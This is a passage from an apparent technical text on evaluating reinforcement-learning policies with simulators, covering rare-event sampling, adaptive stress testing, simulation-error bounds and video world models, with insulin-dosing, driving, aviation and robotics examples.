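The simulator's errors must be independent of the data used for the value estimate. Otherwise, the simulator and the estimate can both be wrong in the same direction about an action missing from those data. One can check this by listing the data used to build each part of the simulator, because the parts often rely on different data. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator in which a physics engine moves the cars, but networks trained on recorded highway traffic control the other drivers. The recordings show people reacting to other people, not to automated cars. If a driving policy had learned from the same recordings, both the policy and the simulated drivers used to test it would lack data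 on how people react to automated cars.

The simulator must also be accurate for the strong actions that the policy takes, and accuracy on the operators' own actions doesn't show that it is. Suppose a simulator assumes that every unit of insulin lowers glucose by the same amount. It might match the records closely for changes of 1 or 2 units and still be far off for a change of 8. Testers can use a short trial run to log the policy's largest actions and unusual combinations of actions, then compare the simulator's response with experiments at those strengths, such as dose-response studies or step tests on a plant. Without such experiments, a good result rests on the simulator's equations alone.

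### What the runs have to include

A simulator test reveals a dangerous action only if its starting states and disturbances lead to states where the action is harmful. A test in which glucose never gets near 80 mg/dL, for instance, won't show the danger of an insulin dose that is harmless at 400. The test must also include patients whom the action would harm. Frost and colleagues tested their policies on six virtual patients. If one patient in ten were unusually sensitive to insulin, a random sample of six would include none of them 53% of the time.

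The tester can log the states the runs visit and count how many fall in the danger region. If few do, the tester can reset the simulator to start some runs there. These runs show what the policy does in the danger region but not how often it would get there. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes another way to spread the tests, which is to choose new ones far from those the policy has already passed. Failures tend to cluster in connected regions of the test space, and so do passes, so a distant test is more likely to find a failure.

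A simulator test can reveal delayed harm only if its episodes last longer than the delay. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), simulated aircraft encounters stopped after 50 seconds, and the near-collisions the paper describes came 36 to 50 seconds in. A limit of 35 seconds would have missed all of them. One came in the last second, so a longer limit might have revealed more. A simple check is to double the length of some episodes. If new kinds of violation appear in the second half, the original episodes were too short. For a drug that builds up in the body, episodes have to continue well beyond the last dose.

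The simulator's decision timing, sensor noise and exploration must match deployment. Lee and colleagues' simulator gave the aircraft noiseless sensors, and its pilots always obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds and later ones after three. A real pilot who takes eight seconds could face a danger that these runs can't show. Mismatches can also exaggerate danger. The simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful, so sudden manoeuvres toward another aircraft were probably more common than in real flight. A tester can vary each delay and noise level over its realistic range to see whether the violation rate changes.

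Tests can easily mishandle exploration, meaning deliberately random actions, because researchers often switch it off for testing. If the deployed policy samples its actions from a distribution, its rare bad choices are part of the risk. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of events that arise only from a model's own random choices, some as rare as one in a billion. If a system keeps learning in use, the test needs to include that learning. Vandergrift and colleagues show a learner whose best saved version scores well even though its performance while learning gets worse over time.

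Finally, the tester must count violations separately, because an average return can hide them, as it did for the earlier dosing policy with its 2% rate of disasters. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this with a second reward that is 1 when a run enters a failure state and 0 otherwise. Because entering a failure state ends the run, the policy's value under this reward, without discounting, equals its probability of failure.

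The definition of a violation also needs care. O'Kelly and colleagues scored danger by the shortest time to collision, measured from the centre of the car. A car's sides are closer to its centre than its bumpers are, so sideswipes scored as more dangerous than head-on or rear-end crashes and made up many of the events rated worst. The insulin study combined dangerously low and dangerously high glucose into one rate, but the two need separate counts.

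### How many runs a test needs

The earlier calculation for rare harms in hospital records also applies to simulator runs, except that a tester can choose $n$. If a policy causes harm with probability $p$ in each independent episode, $n$ runs show it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance of seeing it, $(1-p)^n$ must be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

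Estimating the probability of failure takes many more runs than observing one failure. If each of $n$ independent runs fails with probability $p$, the observed failure rate has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. When failures are rare, reducing this error to 10% takes enough runs to produce about 100 failures.

| Probability of harm per episode | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs to measure it with a 10% error |
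|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 900 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 100 million |

A test often shows no failures at all. The tester can then rule out any $p$ so large that a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives the *rule of three*:

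$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 simulator runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. Even 0.1% may be too high. A policy that harms 0.1% of patients would injure an average of five people a year at a hospital that uses it to treat 5,000 patients annually, yet it would have a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a failure.

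The rule also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the conditions of use. In the insulin study, each policy ran for 180 episodes, 30 on each of six patients. If the episodes were independent, a clean result would put the limit at 1.7%. But if some patients are vulnerable to a policy and others are not, 30 episodes on one patient reveal little about the others. The relevant $n$ is then closer to 6, and up to 39% of patients could be vulnerable despite a clean result.

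### Sampling failures on purpose

With plain sampling, nearly all runs are uneventful. The robot in He and colleagues' study failed in 0.0358% of runs, so a tester would need about 2,800 runs, on average, to see one failure. Search methods try to produce failures sooner. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims for these methods: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure.

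Importance sampling serves the last aim. The tester draws conditions $x_i$ from a distribution $q$ that favours trouble, instead of the normal distribution $p_0$, and weights each failure by how much rarer its conditions normally are:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}$$

Suppose one patient in 1,000 is very sensitive to insulin, and a policy causes severe low blood sugar in 40% of those patients and in nobody else. The policy's failure probability is 0.04%, so plain sampling would need 7,488 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the tester instead makes half the simulated patients sensitive, 100 runs will produce about 20 cases. Weighting each case by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 gives an estimate of 20 × 0.002/100 = 0.04%, which matches the true probability.

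The tester chooses $q$ and knows both distributions exactly, unlike an evaluator working from records. But the coverage condition still applies, so $q$ must give some probability to every set of conditions that can cause a failure.

He and colleagues trained a network to predict which terrain would make the robot fail, and chose risky terrain more often. They also mixed in a small share of uniformly chosen terrain so that any terrain could still be selected. The original policy failed at least 681 times in about 120,000 runs, compared with the roughly 43 failures expected from plain sampling. After further training, the estimated failure rate fell from 0.0358% to 0.0147%.

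He and colleagues also ran 50 weighted trials with a real robot arm. The effective sample size was only 12.44, and the 95% interval for the original policy's failure rate ran from 6.2% to 16.7%. They note that these rates describe their pool of test scenarios, which may not match the conditions in which a robot is used.

### The cross-entropy method

The tester seldom knows in advance which conditions cause failures. The *cross-entropy method* learns a suitable $q$ in rounds. As O'Kelly and colleagues use it, the method works as follows:

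1. Draw a batch of runs from the current distribution, which can start as the normal one.
2. Score each run by how close it came to failure.
3. Take the most dangerous runs, usually between 1% and 20% of the batch, and use the mildest score among them as a temporary failure threshold. Once this passes the real threshold, use the real one.
4. Weight each run beyond the threshold by how likely its conditions are normally, relative to the current distribution. Shift the distribution toward these weighted runs.
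5. Repeat from step 1. At the end, draw a fresh batch from the best distribution found and calculate the weighted failure rate.

The weights in step 4 keep the search near the more likely ways to fail, so it doesn't drift toward ever more extreme conditions. Step 5 uses a fresh batch so that lucky runs that affected the choice of distribution don't also affect the estimate.

Suppose a single number determines whether a policy fails, say a disturbance that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy fails when it exceeds 4, which happens about once in 31,600 runs. The tester draws 1,000 runs per round, uses the most dangerous 10% and moves only the mean. With typical results, the search goes like this:

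| Round | Mean of the disturbance | Threshold | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

About 59% of runs fail when the mean is 4.23. A final batch of 1,000 runs then estimates the failure probability with a typical error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 7 million runs for the same accuracy, compared with 4,000 here.

Real problems have many more dimensions, and the gains are smaller. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six cars on a 2 km stretch of highway, using about 500 numbers to describe the starting positions, speeds and behaviour of the other drivers. They estimated how often the time to collision would fall below various thresholds. The table gives events per million runs, with standard errors, for a driving policy that relied mainly on lidar (laser range-finding).

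| Threshold | Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The method had smaller errors than plain sampling for the rarest events but no advantage for the most common ones. At 0.19 seconds, its estimate was about 2.5 standard errors below the figure from 1.3 million runs, which may mean it undersampled some kinds of near-collision.

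The table doesn't count the runs used in the search, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Using all 600,000 runs for plain sampling would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million at 0.14 seconds, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. For a second policy, which drove by camera, O'Kelly and colleagues needed only 20 search rounds of 1,000 runs, and the cross-entropy method had a clear advantage for the rarest events even with those runs counted.

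### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the likeliest path to a failure. It trains a second reinforcement learner, an adversary, that controls the disturbances while the policy under test tries to cope with them. At each step $t$ the adversary chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft, and receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t|s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

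Here $R_E$ is zero or a positive constant, $d$ is how far the run was from failing, and $p(x_t|s_t)$ is the normal probability density of the disturbance. The distance $d$ guides the adversary before it has found any failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the paths that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest return. Without the log-probability term, the adversary could steer another aircraft straight into the one being tested.

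Lee and colleagues had the collision-avoidance software only as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so their adversary chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, which lets the program return to any earlier moment. It builds a tree of seed sequences. On each pass it follows the seeds $x$ with the highest

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

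where $Q$ is the average return so far, $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets how much the search favours seeds it has seldom tried. Now and then it adds a new random seed. When it reaches a sequence that isn't in the tree, it adds it, finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. It also saves the best run it has seen.

The team tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 passes each, and found failures in 18. Plain sampling found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, they found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other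 two, and all three followed the same climb rate as they closed in on each other. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the system it was to replace, did not. They found such failures in 10 of 2,700 starting situations. When they searched for failures of TCAS alone, they found them in 22.

The 18% is the share of encounters in which a search for failures could produce one, not a collision rate. In random simulations of about 6 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a failure probability of 0.017%. Lee and colleagues note that a search that finds nothing is inconclusive, because there may be no failure or the search may have missed one.

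In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that adaptive stress testing also tends to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same type repeatedly. They widened the search by building knowledge of driving into the reward. The search can also take a lot of computation. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first searched a simple simulator that needs less computation, then adapted the failures to a detailed one. This took far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there directly. Adapting the failures removes false alarms caused by the simple simulator, but the method may miss failures that are possible only in the detailed one.

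Sitorus and colleagues' system from November 2026 tests collision avoidance for ships. In an earlier version, the adversary steered a single ship and found only near-collisions. In the new version, it steers several ships at once and uses past observations as well as the current one, because it can't observe the simulator's full state. Its reward discourages abrupt changes of course, since unrealistic swerves are poor evidence about normal traffic.

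### Recovering the failure probability

The likeliest failure path doesn't give the total probability of failure, because many less likely paths may add up to more. To estimate the total, the tester needs many weighted runs. If the search chooses a disturbance at every step, the weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write it as

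$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(x_t|s_t)}{q(x_t|s_t)}$$

As in off-policy evaluation, such products can become very uneven over long runs. Delecki and colleagues limit this by training a network to choose disturbances based on the current state, so that the runs it produces resemble failures that could happen under normal conditions.

Xu and colleagues trained an adversary to estimate how often a simulated car would crash while turning left at an intersection. The true probability was 1.7 in a million, so plain sampling would need 1,762,193 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. Their method used about 1,000 episodes. Its estimates averaged 2.8 in a million over five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 2.9, so a single estimate gives little more than the order of magnitude.

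In the same study, a biased search gave a badly misleading estimate of the crash probability. In an easier version of the intersection, the car crashed in 6.34% of normal runs, so just 46 such runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one crash. A cross-entropy search made the car crash in more than 44% of its runs, yet its weighted estimate of the crash probability was close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that the search concentrated on a few kinds of crash that are rare in normal traffic and missed the common ones.

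*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) examines this problem in a test with three separate failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook. It addresses the problem partly by using sampling distributions with heavier tails, so that some runs land far from the failures already found. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) draws runs from the unmodified distribution instead of a biased one, and uses a trained classifier to cancel part of the random error. The estimate is right on average however poor the classifier is.

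A simpler safeguard is to draw half the runs from normal conditions and half from the search. The combined distribution gives every set of conditions at least half its normal probability, so no weight can exceed 2, and a kind of failure that the search misses can still turn up in the normal half. The rule of three also applies to that half. If 6,000 such runs include no failure, the 3,000 normal ones put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1%, regardless of which conditions the search chose for the others.

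## When does a passed simulator test mislead?

A policy that completes 3,000 independent simulator runs without a violation probably fails in fewer than about 0.1% of such runs. Whether it is equally safe with real patients or on real roads depends on how well the simulator matches them in the situations the policy creates. Running more tests doesn't improve that match. For example, if a simulated patient can't develop delayed low blood sugar, no number of runs will show whether the policy causes it in real patients.

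### The simulation lemma

A standard result called the *simulation lemma* bounds the gap between a policy's simulated and real values. Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so the simulator can be wrong only about what happens next. Let $P$ be the real transition probabilities and $\hat{P}$ the simulated ones. The *one-step error* $\varepsilon$ is the most that $P$ and $\hat{P}$ differ on the probability of any next-step event, for any state and action. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percentage point and the real chance of low glucose in the next hour is 3%, the simulated chance is between 2% and 4%.

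Let $V$ be the policy's real value and $\hat{V}$ its simulated value. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the immediate reward. Adding and subtracting the real average of $\hat{V}$ then gives

$$V(s)-\hat{V}(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')-\hat{V}(s')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat{V}(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat{P}}\hat{V}(s')\Big]$$

The first term in the large brackets is the gap at the next state, which can't exceed the largest gap anywhere, $\Delta$. The remaining two terms give the effect of one wrong step. Since $\hat{V}$ lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, misplacing a probability of $\varepsilon$ changes its average by at most $\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. So $\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \gamma\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

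$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears twice in the bound because a longer horizon allows more errors and gives each error more future reward to affect. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound therefore grows with the square of the horizon, and that errors in the reward matter much less.

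The lemma is loose because it lets every step's error put all future reward at stake, although a run can part from reality for the first time only once. If the chance of parting is at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and parting costs all the remaining reward, the gap is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))}$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) likewise derives a bound that grows less than proportionally with the transition error, and shows that it is tight, including its constant factors. With a maximum reward of 1 per hour and a one-step error of 1%, the two formulas give:

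| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

According to the lemma, at a discount factor of 0.99, a simulator whose predictions for the next hour are never off by more than one percentage point could still misestimate the value by nearly its full amount.

By the same reasoning, the real probability of a violation over $H$ steps can exceed the simulated one by up to $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$. For 48 hourly decisions and a 1% one-step error, that is 38 percentage points. To keep the excess below 0.1 points, the limit of what 3,000 clean runs can show, the one-step error would have to be about 0.002%. These figures assume the worst case, in which every error leads to harm, whereas a real simulator's errors will often be harmless or cancel out. Even so, good one-hour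 predictions are weak evidence that a two-day infusion is safe.

For continuous quantities, this measure of error is too strict. If a simulator predicts a glucose of exactly 121 mg/dL and the real result is exactly 120, the two share no probability, so $\varepsilon$ is 100%. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) also gives a bound based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions would have to move to match reality. Suppose a change of 1 mg/dL in the next reading alters the simulated value by at most 0.01, and the simulator is off by 2 mg/dL each hour. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the gap is at most 0.95 × 0.01 × 2 × 20 = 0.38, out of a possible 20. This bound works only if the value changes smoothly, which it may not do near a safety limit, where a few mg/dL can separate a good run from a severe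 low.

### Accurate on average, wrong where the policy goes

Applying the first equation again at each following state gives an exact expression for the gap:

$$V(s_0)-\hat{V}(s_0) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad e(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat{V}(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat{P}}\hat{V}(s')$$

The average is over the states and actions that the tested policy would produce in reality. Developers usually measure a simulator's accuracy on recorded data, so they average over the operators' states and actions instead.

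Suppose increases of 8 units per hour make up one in 10,000 recorded decisions, and a simulator gets their effects completely wrong and everything else right. The simulator's average error on the records is 0.01%. If the new policy makes such an increase in 5% of its decisions, the simulator's average error under that policy is 5%, or 500 times as high. Dann and colleagues call the largest such ratio the *coverage constant*, $\kappa$, and use it to calculate a limit on the error in a policy's value from the error measured on data. If the data never contain the action, no finite $\kappa$ exists, and the calculation gives no limit.

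Even a tiny average error can therefore be a serious problem if some policy can reach the faulty transition again and again.

### Policies trained inside a learned simulator

A simulator fitted to the operators' records tends to be least accurate where those records are thin, which is where an aggressive policy goes. Training the policy in the same simulator makes this worse. The training keeps whatever earns a high simulated return, and a policy can earn one by doing the task well or by reaching states where the model is wrong in its favour. (The edge-of-reach problem described earlier is separate, since it arises even in a perfect model.)

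*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, and restricting the choice to a few policies doesn't guarantee safety. However, it derives a horizon within which a policy can avoid a weaker form of exploitation, so short simulated runs are safer than long ones in this respect.

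In *PlayWorld* (2026), robot policies practised inside learned video models. In several comparison runs, the policies partly collapsed into actions that made little sense in reality but earned high rewards in the model. Small errors in depth or contact were enough to turn a failed grasp into a simulated success. These runs could show improvement in the model while the real success rate fell. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to limit the effect of model errors by scoring how far each generated segment departs from real dynamics and penalising the worst segments during training.

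Passing a test in the simulator used to train a policy is poor evidence that the policy is safe, and passing in a second simulator fitted to the same records adds little.

### Video models as safety tests

A *video world model* generates the camera images that a robot would see after each action. The policy acts on those images as if they were real, so it can be tested in a closed loop without anyone writing equations for cloth, liquids or hands.

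In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted the Veo 2 video generator to a two-armed robot with four cameras. It tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The team compared the predictions, including those for altered scenes, with more than 1,600 real trials.

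The model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones. The team then used an image editor to alter the scenes in four ways: a new background, a small toy as a distraction, a large one, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. For each condition, the team also found the largest real difference in success rate between it and any condition that the model ranked in the wrong order relative to it. These differences averaged 6 percentage points. Four kinds of change are few for estimating a correlation, but the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would be hardest for the policy. The videos also showed why, with the policy reaching for a familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

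For the safety tests, the team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. When the simulated robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!", its gripper touched a person's hand. When it was told to close a laptop, it closed the lid with a pair of scissors still inside. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

This is good evidence that a video model can find real dangers, since a real trial can confirm each one, but it doesn't show how many dangers the model misses. The team gives examples but doesn't report what share of the simulated hazards recurred in reality, or how often the robot was dangerous in scenes where the video looked safe. The model also has known weaknesses that matter for safety, including trouble simulating contact, particularly with small objects, and sometimes making an object appear from nowhere.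 Its eight-second runs can't show harm that takes longer to develop, and a video of a gripper touching a hand doesn't show how much force it applies. Longer runs may be much less accurate, as Deng and colleagues found when they compared other video models with fitted Q-evaluation.

The team plans to replace its human judges with automated ones, which could introduce another kind of false pass. *CriticHack* (2026) examines learned models that score a robot's performance from camera images. Developers usually trust such a scorer if it gives successes higher scores than failures and if training on its scores raises the success rate. A policy can still learn a new mistake when the scorer meets both conditions. When researchers used one scorer to train a policy to open a drawer, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the policy opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9.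 Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised only the success rate. A simple repair worked without human labels. The researchers re-rendered the images with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, then scored them again.

### Safe policies that fail the test

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in the simulator can be above or below its real value, so a simulator can also make a policy look worse than it is. For example, a simulator that exaggerates patients' sensitivity to insulin will show dangerously low blood sugar that would not occur in real patients.

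The Veo-based model consistently predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved, and the video models in Deng and colleagues' five-task test also greatly underestimated success. In *PlayWorld*, by contrast, some policies looked better in the model than in reality. The difference is probably due to where the policies were trained. The *PlayWorld* policies had practised inside the model, so training could select for behaviour that benefited from its errors. The Gemini policies tested in the Veo-based model had learned from real demonstrations and had not adapted to its errors, so an unexpected glitch during a grasp was more likely to spoil it than rescue it.

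A simulator test can also cause harm by rejecting safe policies. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate policies are dangerous, and the test rejects 9 of those 10 but also 20% of the safe ones. It rejects 27 policies, 18 of them safe. If the existing policy is worse than those 18, rejecting them keeps a worse policy in use.

A simulated violation is usually easier to check than a test with no violations, because it involves a particular state, action and kind of harm. The DeepMind team checked its examples with props. For a drug, one could compare the predicted fall in glucose with dose-response studies. Past simulator errors alone are not a good reason to clear a policy, but a policy should not be rejected over a violation that depends on an object appearing from nowhere.

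### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

When limited real trials are acceptable, a tester can use them to measure the simulator's error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robot arms. They run the policy in $n$ situations both in reality, with score $Y_i$, and in simulation, with score $f_i$, and in $N$ further situations in simulation only. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real average is

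$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 situations tested both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation but only 70% in reality. Subtracting this 18-point gap from 90% gives an estimated real success rate of 72%. The same correction works when the simulator is too harsh, but it then raises the estimate.

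With plenty of simulated runs, the remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the difference between real and simulated scores, $Y_i - f_i$. If the two scores have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the real scores. The method is therefore more precise than real trials alone only if $\rho$ is above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested this with 60 paired trials at a time on a real arm picking up various household objects. For a policy whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, the confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method needed over 25% fewer hardware trials than real testing alone to reach the same precision. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer. When the researchers restricted that policy to easier starting positions, the correlation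 fell to about −0.05 and the simulator didn't help.

The guarantee assumes that the situations are random draws from the conditions of use, that paired runs match, and that the score has known bounds. The experiment only approximated the first assumption, because most of the extra simulated objects came from an online collection and had no real counterparts. The method also estimates an average, and an interval 16 percentage points wide can't show that a policy causes harm in fewer than 0.1% of runs. Paired trials of a potentially fatal dose would also be unethical.

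### Control variates

A *control variate* corrects one measurement using a related one whose average is known. If $X$ is a real result and $Y$ the matching simulated one, the corrected result is

$$Z = X - \lambda\,(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y])$$

The correction averages to zero, so the simulator's bias can't shift the estimate on average. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its original size, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance, the same reduction as collecting about 2.8 times as many real results. If the correlation is zero, the best $\lambda$ is also zero, so the simulator has no effect on the estimate.

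In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a Q-function's training errors. For each real transition, they reset the simulator to the same state, take the same action and compare the results. They tested the method on a simulated humanoid, using a version with altered gravity as the imperfect simulator. The method estimated Q-values more accurately than real data alone, however much real data was available. Simply mixing real and simulated data worked best when real data was scarcest, but the new method overtook it at about 2,000 real samples, after which the mixture's bias mattered more.

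The method assumes that the real data came from the policy under evaluation, so someone must already have run it. The offline version, which learns a new policy, assumes that the researchers know the behaviour policy and can also run it in the simulator to collect data. Both versions need an accurate estimate of how often each state and action occurs in reality relative to the simulator, and a simulator that can be reset to any real state. Resetting is easy when the state is a robot's joint positions and speeds, but a hospital can't measure everything that determines how a patient will respond to insulin.

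Badithela and colleagues tested an earlier control-variate method for confidence intervals and found that, with small samples, its intervals could contain the true value less often than the stated rate.

### Reweighting the simulator with old records

Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, need no real trials of the new policy. They run it in a simulator, then give more weight to the states and actions that it would reach more often in reality. Estimating those weights from the records alone means comparing the new policy's real behaviour, which nobody has seen, with the recorded behaviour. Katdare and colleagues split this ratio in two:

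$$\frac{d^{\pi}_{\text{real}}}{d_{\text{records}}} = \frac{d^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}}{d_{\text{records}}} \times \frac{d^{\pi}_{\text{real}}}{d^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}}$$

Here each $d$ is the share of time spent in a state and action. The first factor on the right may be large, but researchers can learn it directly because they have samples of both distributions. The second factor is hard to observe but should be close to 1 if the simulator is good.

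Combining the simulator with records gave the best results in every test. On a real robot arm, the combined method's mean squared error was about 62% lower than the simulator's alone and 87% lower than that of the best records-only method. The simulator alone also outperformed the records-only methods on the arm, but did far worse than they did on a simulated running robot.

The method assumes that the records cover the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. If they don't, the first factor has a denominator of zero. The researchers ensured good coverage by having people steer the arm around its workspace, but hospital staff don't explore the range of drug doses in this way. Accuracy also fell markedly once the difference between the simulator and reality passed 60%. The arm ran a hand-designed controller, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for a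 policy that training has drawn toward actions the records cover poorly.

### Training the simulator on its worst mistakes

Dann and colleagues try to make the simulator itself harder to exploit. Instead of minimising its average error, they minimise the largest gap between real and simulated value that any policy under consideration could produce:

$$\min_{\hat{P}}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_{\pi}(P) - V_{\pi}(\hat{P})\big|$$

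One method trains an adversary whose reward is the simulator's one-step error. The adversary learns to reach the situations where the simulator's predictions are least accurate, and the real transitions it collects there become new training data.

On five control tasks, this reduced the error in regions with abrupt changes, such as ground contact, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. In one task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 even though the error in those regions fell by more than half, so a developer comparing average errors would have chosen the worse simulator. In a separate experiment with four tasks, policies trained entirely inside the improved simulators performed close to the best possible level in all four, while policies trained inside ordinary learned simulators failed in three.

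The method assumes that the adversary can collect new data from the real system, and in the second experiment it used a million steps of such data. The adversary is designed to visit situations where nobody can predict what will happen. This is harmless when the "real" system is another piece of software, as it was here, but unacceptable with patients.

### Digital twins that rank policies correctly

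People often use a simulator only to choose among several policies, so ranking the policies correctly matters more than predicting their outcomes exactly. Amad and van der Schaar (2026) prove in *DT²* that if a model can't represent the real system exactly, the version with the lowest one-step error will rank some policies wrongly under some reward function.

In one of their examples, the state $x$ changes by $a - a^3$, plus some noise, after an action $a$, and a higher state is better. The records contain actions spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5. The best straight-line fit to these data slopes downward because the cubic term dominates for large actions. Three policies always choose −0.58, 0 and 0.58, respectively. The true changes are about −0.38, 0 and 0.38, so the last policy is best, but ranking them by the fitted line reverses the order.

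One remedy is to estimate each policy's value by fitted Q-evaluation, then penalise the simulator during training if its simulated runs rank the policies differently from those estimates. Across six control tasks, this cut the average loss from choosing the wrong policy by 54% but raised the error in one-step predictions by 17%. In a simulated cancer case with five treatment plans, it raised the rank correlation between the simulator's order and the true order from 0.10 to 0.64.

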